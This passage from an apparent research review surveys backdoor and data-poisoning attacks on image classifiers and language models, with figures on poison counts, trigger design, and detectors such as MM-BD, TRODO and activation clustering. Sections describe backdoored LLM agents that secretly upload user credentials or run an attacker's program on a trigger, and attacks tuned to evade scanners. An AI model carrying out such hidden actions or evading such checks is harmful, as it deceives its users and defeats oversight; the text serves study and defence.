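Gu and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, in which a customer adapts the network to a new task. They took a backdoored US sign classifier, kept the convolutional layers that extract visual features, and retrained the remaining layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger lowered the new classifier's accuracy.

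| Source of the Swedish classifier | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The neurons that detected the trigger survived because the customer never retrained their layers, but the backdoor became much weaker. It made the Swedish classifier less accurate but did not reliably produce the class the attacker chose. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy, which matches the gap between the honest and amplified networks on triggered signs. To get that drop, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20, which someone who only contributes data could not do.

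In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who could add a few images to the training data of a face recognition system but could not see the other images and did not know the network's design. The system learned to identify 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames and accepted an answer only if the confidence was above 0.85. A network trained without the attacker's images was 97.83% accurate on clean images.

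| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of all images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations of one photograph | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% | 97.50–97.85% |
| Random pattern over the whole image | 115 | 0.02% | 97.4% | 97.82% |
| Sunglasses pasted onto the face | 57 | 0.01% | about 90% | 97.50–98.00% |
| Black-framed glasses, faint in the training images | 57 | 0.01% | 7.3% | 97.50–98.00% |

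The poisoned images are a tiny share of the data partly because the data covered so many people. The average person had fewer than 500 images, so 57 poisoned ones would be roughly a tenth of the images with the target's name. The choice of trigger also mattered a lot. Chen and colleagues suggested that the sunglasses were easier to learn than the black frames because they cover more of the face.

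For the random pattern, they blended a pattern k into each image x using the formula

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x.

A small α makes the pattern hard to see in the training data, and the attacker can use a larger α later. After training with α = 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time when the attacker used α = 0.2 again and 97.4% of the time with α = 0.5. A defender who finds a faint pattern in the data may therefore underestimate how well a stronger version would work.

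Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses, from five angles each. To test one person, they trained with photographs of the other four and some digitally edited images. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two friends. For the other three, success stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned images they worked in at least one photograph of each person. These rates are rough because five photographs per person allow only steps of 20 percentage points.

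*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who had no training data, only a finished network of the kind developers publish for download. The researchers searched for an input pattern that strongly activated a chosen neuron and used this pattern as the trigger. They then generated artificial inputs that the network assigned to each class with high confidence, and retrained some of the later layers on these inputs with and without the trigger. When the inputs were faces, most looked nothing like the people they stood in for, but retraining on them preserved most of the network's accuracy.

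The attack succeeded on 95.5% of triggered images in face recognition, 100% of recordings in speech recognition and 90.8% of sentences in a model that judged whether a text was positive. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6, 3 and 3.5 points. Retraining took less than four hours on a laptop. An arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger. The attacker could choose the trigger's shape, but its colours had to come from the search. Keeping the original training data private therefore does little to protect against someone who can alter and republish the model.

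### What later attacks changed

Anyone looking through the poisoned road sign data would notice stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) avoided these wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. On its own, this teaches the network very little about the trigger, because the network can lower its loss on a bird photograph labelled "bird" by recognising the bird and ignoring the trigger.

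The attacker therefore alters the bird first, slightly enough that people still see a bird. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) describes one version, which uses PGD against a second network to make the image harder to classify. This makes the bird's usual features less useful in training, so the trigger becomes easier to learn than those features. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes another version, in which the attacker slightly modifies images of the target class so that their internal features resemble those of images with the trigger. A person checking the data would find no wrong labels and no trigger.

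Backdoor attacks that keep the labels correct generally need a larger share of poisoned data and succeed less often than those that change labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 attacks that keep the labels correct in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. Checking labels by hand therefore makes a backdoor harder to plant but does not rule it out.

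Other researchers changed the trigger itself. Many defences assume that one fixed pattern sets off the backdoor in every image, and trigger inversion searches for that pattern. Abbasi and colleagues describe "input-aware" attacks, in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image, so a trigger taken from one image does not work on another. They also describe WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. This moves existing pixels without adding a patch, so a defender who looks for a patch will not find one.

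A trigger can also be something that cameras record anyway, such as a reflection in glass, so it need not look out of place. If the trigger is a physical object, an attacker doesn't need digital access to the image when the model is in use. Abbasi and colleagues report that sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes can be very effective triggers, but that they are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

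*CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. Neither object is suspicious by itself, since the trigger is the way the person and the umbrella are arranged. In a video test with an object detector, the attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off once that share exceeded 0.9%, while performance on scenes without the trigger stayed stable. However, passers-by with umbrellas could set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

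### Moving the trigger in a vision transformer

Most of these attacks put the trigger in the same position as in the training images. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of moving it, comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use self-attention to weigh each patch against the others. In the convolutional networks, the attack's success depended strongly on the trigger's position. In the transformers, a trigger learned in one patch also worked in neighbouring patches, and it worked more widely if the training images had it in more than one place.

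The PASTA attack builds on this finding. It trains the transformer with the trigger in several positions, and then succeeds wherever in the image the trigger appears, with an average success rate of 99.13% across four datasets. The attack also keeps the trigger faint and limits how much it changes the network's attention, because one existing defence puts a black patch over the part of the image that receives the most attention.

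A defender of a vision transformer therefore cannot assume that a trigger stays in one place. However, PASTA alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the network's weights, so poisoning the data is not enough. The attacker has to control the training, as an outsourced trainer or a model supplier would.

### Poisoned documents in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on example answers and often train it further to favour better answers. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages, but web text is the hardest to check because there is so much of it.

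In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours they planted were still measurable after clean fine-tuning and preference training. The simplest attack, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, persisted even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

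If an attack must poison a fixed share of the training data, it becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attacks do need a fixed share. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

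The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is

exp(average of −log p(token)).

Perplexity is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded.

Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

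Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results. In the Llama experiment, though, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, so poisoned examples always made up half of the harmful requests. Only the amount of unrelated data varied.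 The experiment does not show what would happen if the refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned examples.

### Why the count matters more than the share

The stop sign example suggests part of the reason. Suppose the training set grows from 1,000 stop signs to 100,000, but still contains only ten with the yellow square. A network that ignores the square now minimizes its loss by giving each stop sign a 0.01% probability of being a speed-limit sign. Each poisoned photograph then adds 9.2 to the loss, up from 4.6, so the extra clean data do not reduce what the network gains by learning the trigger.

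Clean examples also rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor directly. It can still weaken the backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data.

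Souly and colleagues pointed out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may also help the attacker by offsetting any dilution by clean text. They found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into the same training step. They suspected that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would explain why attacks with very few poisoned examples fail, but they left this for further study.

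Still, the share of poisoned data can matter in other ways. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of training with a squared-error loss. In this model, a larger poisoned share reduces reliance on the genuine features of the data and increases reliance on a weak trigger, but it can reduce reliance on a strong trigger.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of count and share in an experiment on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of conversations. When given a date in 2026, the backdoored agent did the requested work but also uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. With the full training set, it did this for at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

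They then did 161 fine-tuning runs with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when 750 would have made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss but success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

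The clean examples taught the agent when not to misbehave, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within this limit.

These results support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. The results also show that 250 poisoned examples is not a universal threshold. The number needed may depend on the planted behaviour, the training method and the standard for success, all of which differed between the two studies.

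### Later training can keep or remove a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive such training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their trigger was meant to make a command-line agent run a command that downloaded and executed an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

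The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request without further action by the attacker. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the command.

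| Model size | Success with file paths | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so neither the amount nor the proportion of poisoned text explains the rise with model size. Larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through later training, as Hu and colleagues suggested. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning.

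The form of the poisoned documents strongly affected the backdoor's success rate. The results in the table come from documents that state the link between trigger and command as fact. Documents that instead showed example conversations with the backdoor in action led to a success rate of only 3.2% for file paths in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggested that clean training overwrites a copied response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look more like ordinary technical writing.

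The attack was far weaker at lower doses. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, success after all the later training fell from 20.0% at the 0.1% dose to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. A dose 20 times as large as 2,500 documents gave only 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attributed to random variation. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, yet the backdoor rarely worked, even with 32 attempts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they show that a number of documents sufficient for one behaviour right after pretraining does not guarantee a reliable attack on a finished agent.

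Later training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests, and the attack then succeeded on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Clean preference training disabled this backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of training lowered the success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%, possibly because the preference data dealt with harmful requests. Such data directly correct a backdoor that affects refusals, but contain little to correct a hidden association between file paths and a command.

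### Poison that skips the filters

In these pretraining experiments, the researchers added poisoned documents directly to the training data. A real attacker would have to publish the documents somewhere and hope that they got through the developer's collection and filtering. Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, a collection of already filtered web text, so their success rates don't measure how many documents a filter would have removed. A quality filter might easily catch the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used.

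*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated a 0.13% chance that text planted in a web comment would reach a filtered training set. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. However, 250 comments might not work as well as 250 documents written entirely by the attacker, since a comment shares its page with other text.

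These results may also not hold for the leading commercial models, which are much larger than the ones tested. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Hu and colleagues took through the full process had 4 billion. Many developers also now add a stage of training on selected high-quality text after the main pretraining. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage and consider its effect on poisoning unknown.

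## Experiments on why triggers produce high confidence

Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Networks can be similarly confident on fooling images and other out-of-distribution inputs, which, like the trigger, are absent from the ordinary training data. Several research groups have used this resemblance to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger.

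### Overfitting to a repeated pattern

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, proposed that triggers produce high confidence because the network overfits them. A trigger, like the yellow square on the stop signs, looks much the same in every poisoned image, while the ordinary features of a class vary. In their account, neurons that feed the target class become abnormally active, which raises that class's logit, and the logits of the other classes fall. Both effects widen the target class's margin.

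A linear classifier, whose logit for class k is ⟨w_k, x⟩, illustrates the argument. Suppose that training gives every example, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x from source class s,

⟨w_s, x⟩ − ⟨w_t, x⟩ ≥ τ.

The same image with the trigger v added has the target label t, so

⟨w_t, x + v⟩ − ⟨w_s, x + v⟩ ≥ τ.

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

⟨w_t, v⟩ − ⟨w_s, v⟩ ≥ 2τ.

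The trigger has to outweigh the image's evidence for its true class and still leave the target class ahead by τ, so on its own it favours the target class by at least 2τ. This minimum doesn't limit the margins of other classes, which might be equally large on some inputs. It also applies only to the classes whose images the attacker poisoned.

The main support for the account is therefore experimental. In a small test with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained two networks on 1,500 clean points, adding 10 poisoned points for the first and 100 for the second. Both networks were about 91% accurate on clean points, and the trigger worked 92% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both networks, and it stood out more in the second.

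### Searching for the largest margin

The MM-BD scanner estimates this maximum for each class c:

r_c = max over valid images x of [z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x)],

where z_k(x) is the logit of class k. It starts from 30 images of random pixels, follows the gradient uphill while keeping the pixels within their valid range, and takes the best result. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their fooling images in much the same way, but they maximised confidence. Confidence is less useful here because it levels off near 1, so it hardly distinguishes a margin of 10 from a margin of 20.

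The scanner then checks whether the largest of the K values is out of line with the rest. It fits a gamma distribution to the other K − 1 values and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1),

where H(r) is the probability of a value below r under the fitted distribution. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several values tends to be high anyway. With ten classes, a value at the 99th percentile gives p = 0.09, and one at the 99.9th gives p = 0.009. If p is below 0.05, the scanner reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

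Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested the scanner on CIFAR-10 networks with five kinds of trigger, training 30 networks for each attack. They counted a detection only if the scanner also identified the right target class. When the attacker poisoned images from all nine other classes, the scanner detected 90% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger. With a single source class it detected 77% to 90%, which fits the linear argument, since a trigger then has to beat only one other class. The scanner correctly judged 26 of 30 clean networks to be clean. It needs no clean images, and a scan took about 27 seconds.

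### Capping the activations

If a backdoor works through abnormally active neurons, limiting their activity should disable it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues turned this into a repair that leaves all the weights unchanged. It replaces each activation a with min(a, u), where u is a cap chosen for that neuron, or for a whole filter in a convolutional network. The defender finds the caps by minimising

average of (capped logit − original logit)² over clean images and classes + λ × (total size of the caps).

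The first term preserves the network's output on clean images, and the second lowers the caps. The procedure adjusts λ to keep accuracy on clean images at 95% or more.

With 20 clean images per class, the caps cut the average attack success rate from 91–100% to 2–12% for four of the five CIFAR-10 triggers. Clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 87–91%. The success rate of the fifth trigger, a faint chessboard pattern across the whole image, stayed above 99%.

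The chessboard result counts against part of the explanation, because it shows that a large margin does not require abnormally active neurons. The scanner caught 87% to 90% of the chessboard backdoors, so the target class had a large margin, but the pattern raised the internal activations only slightly above those for clean images. Many small increases may add up to the same effect.

### Triggers that lie off the data

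In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) worked out which triggers an attacker should prefer. They study classification with two classes, where the attacker shifts a share ρ of the training inputs by a fixed vector η and gives them all the target label. The attack succeeds if, as training data increases, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as the errors of an unpoisoned model on clean inputs.

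For a large enough trigger, they proved that the error on triggered inputs is at most

R/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^a.

Here R is the model's error on data like its poisoned training set, and C and a are constants that depend on the loss. The quantity h is the chance that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. More data reduces R but not h. If clean inputs often vary that much in the trigger's direction, the model cannot reliably distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

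The trigger's direction therefore matters greatly. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A trigger of length 12 has h = 0.76 in the first direction and 0.003 in the second. For normally distributed data, the best trigger points in the direction of least variance, and the length it needs grows like √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million increases that length by only about 40%. A trigger of any length works in a direction where the clean data do not vary.

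Digit images come close to that last case because their corner pixels are nearly always dark. Wang, Kundu and colleagues put a square patch in the corner of MNIST images and varied its brightness. At a brightness of 3 out of 255, the network classified 91% of triggered images as the target class, but its accuracy on clean images was only 89%. At 30, both figures were 99%. So very faint triggers can work, but real networks separate triggered images from clean ones less easily than the theorem suggests.

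A good trigger moves an input away from the clean data while changing it as little as possible. Clean examples do not constrain the network's output there, so the poisoned examples determine it. The theorem is about error rates and does not predict how confident the network will be.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also found that the direction of least variance is best, but that a stronger training trigger is not always better. It assumes that the trigger has a fixed strength when the attacker finally uses it, as a sticker on a sign might. For a linear model with squared-error loss and a training trigger of strength α, the weight the model puts on the trigger's direction is approximately

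Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive constants that do not depend on α. This rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls. A model can fit a very strong trigger with little weight, and the weaker trigger used later then has little effect. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same rise and fall. Wang, Kundu and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing, so in their analysis a larger trigger is always better.

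### Pushing unfamiliar images towards high confidence

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added known triggers to OOD images, including random noise, and ran them through networks with the matching backdoors. Confidence rose significantly compared with a clean network for many kinds of trigger, so the trigger alone was enough to raise confidence on images unlike the training data.

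A defender does not have the trigger. Their scanner, TRODO, instead uses PGD to find small changes that raise confidence on OOD images, on the assumption that this will be easier in a backdoored network. Its score is the average rise,

S = (1/n) Σ [s(x_i*) − s(x_i)],

where s is the network's confidence, x_i is one of n OOD images and x_i* is the same image after ten PGD steps. The total change to an image, measured as Euclidean distance, cannot exceed ε.

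If the defender has some clean images, TRODO distorts, rotates and cuts up their contents to make near-OOD images. If the defender has none, it does the same to pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs. Near-OOD images work better because they start closer to the regions the network treats as in-distribution.

The choice of ε matters because, as Sehwag and colleagues found, a large enough change makes almost any ordinary network confident. To choose ε, the defender trains a clean network of the same design on a public dataset, then finds the smallest change that raises its average confidence on OOD images from about 1/K to 0.5. With ten classes, that is a rise of about 0.4. A backdoored network whose confidence rose from 0.1 to 0.9 under the same limit would score 0.8.

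TRODO also uses the clean network to set the threshold. It converts the rise in confidence S_i for each OOD image to −log(1 − S_i) and fits a normal distribution to the results. It then sets the threshold so that the largest of 50 such values from a clean network would fall below it with 95% probability. For ResNet-18 the threshold was 1.15, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.68.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the scanner on networks trained on five image datasets with eight kinds of attack. Half of the networks were clean, so guessing would give 50%. The average accuracies for ResNet-18 were:

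| Networks | TRODO, some clean data | TRODO, no clean data | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 90.7% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| One target class, adversarial training | 87.3% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| Every class a target | 87.5% | 79.2% | 48.7% |
| Every class a target, adversarial training | 86.1% | 78.8% | 37.2% |

MM-BD also needs no clean data, so its fairest comparison is with the middle column. The two scanners were equally accurate on ordinary networks with one target class. TRODO did much better on adversarially trained networks, which remain easier to attack from OOD images than from familiar ones. It also did better when every class was a target, because MM-BD then has no unaffected classes to compare with. Even in that case, Wang, Xiang and colleagues could separate backdoored networks from clean ones almost perfectly by comparing their margins.

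TRODO's accuracy depends on choices that a defender may get wrong. On CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% when the OOD images came from a similar set of photographs and 78.7% when they came from pictures of clothing. On digit networks, the clothing pictures gave the higher accuracy, 94.6% compared with 70.9% for the photographs. The defender therefore needs some idea of what the network was trained on. Accuracy also varied with the confidence level used to set ε. On CIFAR-10 it was 91.0% at a level of 0.5, 81.0% at 0.6 and 87.5% at 0.7. The default of 0.5 was the best setting for four of the five datasets, so a new dataset might well give lower accuracy.

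The scanner did worse on TrojAI, the collection of test networks from IARPA's research programme. Its accuracy was between 77% and 86% in the first five rounds but 61.3% in round 11, where MM-BD's accuracy was 51.3%.

Mirzaei and colleagues also derived a lower bound, for linear models and a simplified two-layer network, on sensitivity to small changes. The bound grows in proportion to the trigger's size and the share of poisoned data. It cannot hold for triggers of every size, because a linear model fitted by least squares needs only a fixed total response to the trigger, so a trigger twice as large needs about half the weight. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* found the same decline for large triggers. The evidence for TRODO is therefore mainly its test results.

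### Maximal confidence in the Rayan contest

One task in the Rayan AI Contest, run by Sharif University of Technology, was to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. The test networks were hidden, and teams had 1% of each network's training data. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second with 78% accuracy, one percentage point behind the winner. The entry searched for the highest confidence it could produce for each class, then checked whether any class stood out.

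The entry started from MM-BD, so it is not fully independent evidence. MM-BD itself reached only about 60% on the task. MM-BD searches over pixels, whereas the entry searched over the features after an early block of the network, starting from those of real, clean images. It then fitted an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest and reported a backdoor if p was below 0.08.

Starting from real images worked better than starting from random values, which suggests that a search for abnormal confidence does not have to begin with OOD inputs. But the team compared many layers and distributions and kept the ones that worked best. Its fixed search settings were stable across datasets but might not suit networks of a different design.

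### Weak triggers, ordinary features and false alarms

If a large margin comes from overfitting the trigger, weaker backdoors should be harder to find. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this with a clean-label attack at four poisoning rates, scanning ten networks at each:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
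| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

Missing the weakest backdoor matters little, because it hardly works. The second row is more worrying, because the scan missed four of the ten networks and an attack that succeeds two times in three is still useful. But detection does not always require strong overfitting. The scanner found all five backdoors in networks trained with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence, even though the margins of all classes were much smaller than usual.

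An attacker who controls training can also remove the large margin. In one test, Wang, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network to lower the target class's maximum margin and raise those of the other classes. The trigger still worked 96% of the time and clean accuracy was 88.8%, but the scanner gave p = 0.34 and missed the backdoor. A reliable backdoor therefore does not need an unusually large margin. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for the whole of ordinary training. A simpler version that only lowered the target's margin also escaped the scanner at its strongest setting, but the attack succeeded less often. Activation capping still disabled the backdoors made with this simpler version.

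TRODO was more robust in its own adaptive tests. At worst, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.3% with one target class and from 87.5% to 75.9% when every class was a target. One of the two attacks was meant to shrink the rise in confidence that TRODO measures, but its published formula rewards a larger difference between the outputs before and after the PGD change. If the experiments used that formula, they provide little evidence of how TRODO would perform against an attacker who tries to shrink the rise.

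Triggers that occur in ordinary images are a harder test of the connection between backdoors and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Umbrellas and sunglasses vary in shape, angle and lighting, so a network might overfit them less than a fixed patch, and a photograph that contains one may not be out-of-distribution. The tests of MM-BD and TRODO on images mostly used artificial patterns, warps and colour shifts, so they don't settle whether the connection holds for ordinary objects. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that a plain white square activates only when the image also has an ordinary feature, such as a smile or rain. None of the eleven defences tested, including MM-BD, was robust to it.

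Clean networks can have large margins too. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks on more pictures of trucks than of anything else, and the scanner raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. The scanner also detected a backdoored network trained on equal numbers of pictures per class (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷), so imbalance does not explain its detection of backdoors. In another test, they trained a clean network to have a large margin for one class. The network was 91.4% accurate, but the scanner flagged it with p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

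Some clean networks have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, known as natural Trojans. On point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, the scanner detected 7 of 10 backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean networks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suspected that natural Trojans caused these weaker results. An abnormally large margin is therefore a reason to examine a network further, but it does not prove that someone tampered with it.

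A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. Across all the CIFAR-10 networks tested, the scanner flagged 11.3% of clean networks at the usual threshold of 0.05, more than twice the intended 5%, and caught 91.3% of backdoored ones. At 0.005, it flagged no clean networks and still caught 82.3% of backdoored ones.

### Backdoors in OOD detectors

Since a trigger can make noise look familiar, an attacker can also use one to get past an OOD detector. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents a poisoning attack designed for this purpose, in which the attacker has access to 10% of the training data. The attack uses two kinds of trigger, both faint patterns computed on a substitute network.

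The first kind makes unfamiliar images look familiar to the network. The attacker heavily distorts training images so they can stand in for outliers, adds a pattern specific to each class, and labels the images as ordinary members of that class. The network learns to treat the pattern as a sign of the class.

The second kind makes familiar images look unfamiliar. The attacker adds a pattern to pictures and puts each altered picture in the training data once under every label. The network minimises its loss on these copies by giving every class the same probability, which lowers its confidence whenever the pattern appears. Labelling altered dog pictures only as "dog" would have the opposite effect, because the network would learn to associate the pattern with dogs.

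On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the poisoned network separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.841 when there were no triggers. With triggers, the AUROC fell to 0.023, which means the detector ranked nearly every pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in the wrong order. Seven backdoor defences raised the AUROC only to between 0.092 and 0.158.

Nine older backdoor attacks gave detection AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.60 with their triggers present. Taghavi and Mirzaei considered this effect weak, which they said was because those attacks target the boundaries between known classes. But a detector with an AUROC near 0.5 is useless on triggered inputs, even though these attacks weren't designed to defeat it. The much larger effect of Taghavi and Mirzaei's own attack may not come entirely from the poisoning. Its triggers are adversarial perturbations, which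 often carry over from one network to another, so they might also lower the AUROC of a network with no backdoor.

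## Laboratory tests of backdoor detection

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model or in each input as it arrives. Every method relies on a side effect of the backdoor, such as poisoned examples that form a separate group or a class that inputs can be pushed into with unusually small changes. An attacker who knows the side effect can try to remove it. In the tests below, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could count missed backdoors and false alarms exactly, but only for the kinds of attack they included.

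### Two groups in one class

A defender who has the training data can train a network on it and examine the features the network computes for each example. A network trained on the poisoned road signs labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit", but it responds to the ordinary features of the class in the first and to stop-sign features plus the trigger in the second. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference, which should separate the target class into two groups of examples in the last hidden layer.

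Activation clustering looks for these groups one class at a time. It collects the last hidden layer's activations for all examples with a given label and reduces them to fewer dimensions, because clustering works poorly in high dimensions. It then splits them into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

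K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the defender still has to judge whether the split is real. One measure is the silhouette score. If an example's average distance is a to the others in its own cluster and b to those in the other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

With a = 1 and b = 5, the score is 0.8, which suggests two real groups. With a = 4 and b = 5, it is 0.2, and the split is probably arbitrary. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a later method that uses a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters and then examines each cluster separately.

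*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) does without clusters. For each class, it finds the direction v in which the features vary most, then scores example j by its distance from the class average along that direction:

s_j = |⟨h_j − h̄, v⟩|,

where h_j is the example's feature vector and h̄ is the average for the class. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains the reasoning: a trigger adds the same feature to every poisoned example, which stretches the class in one direction.

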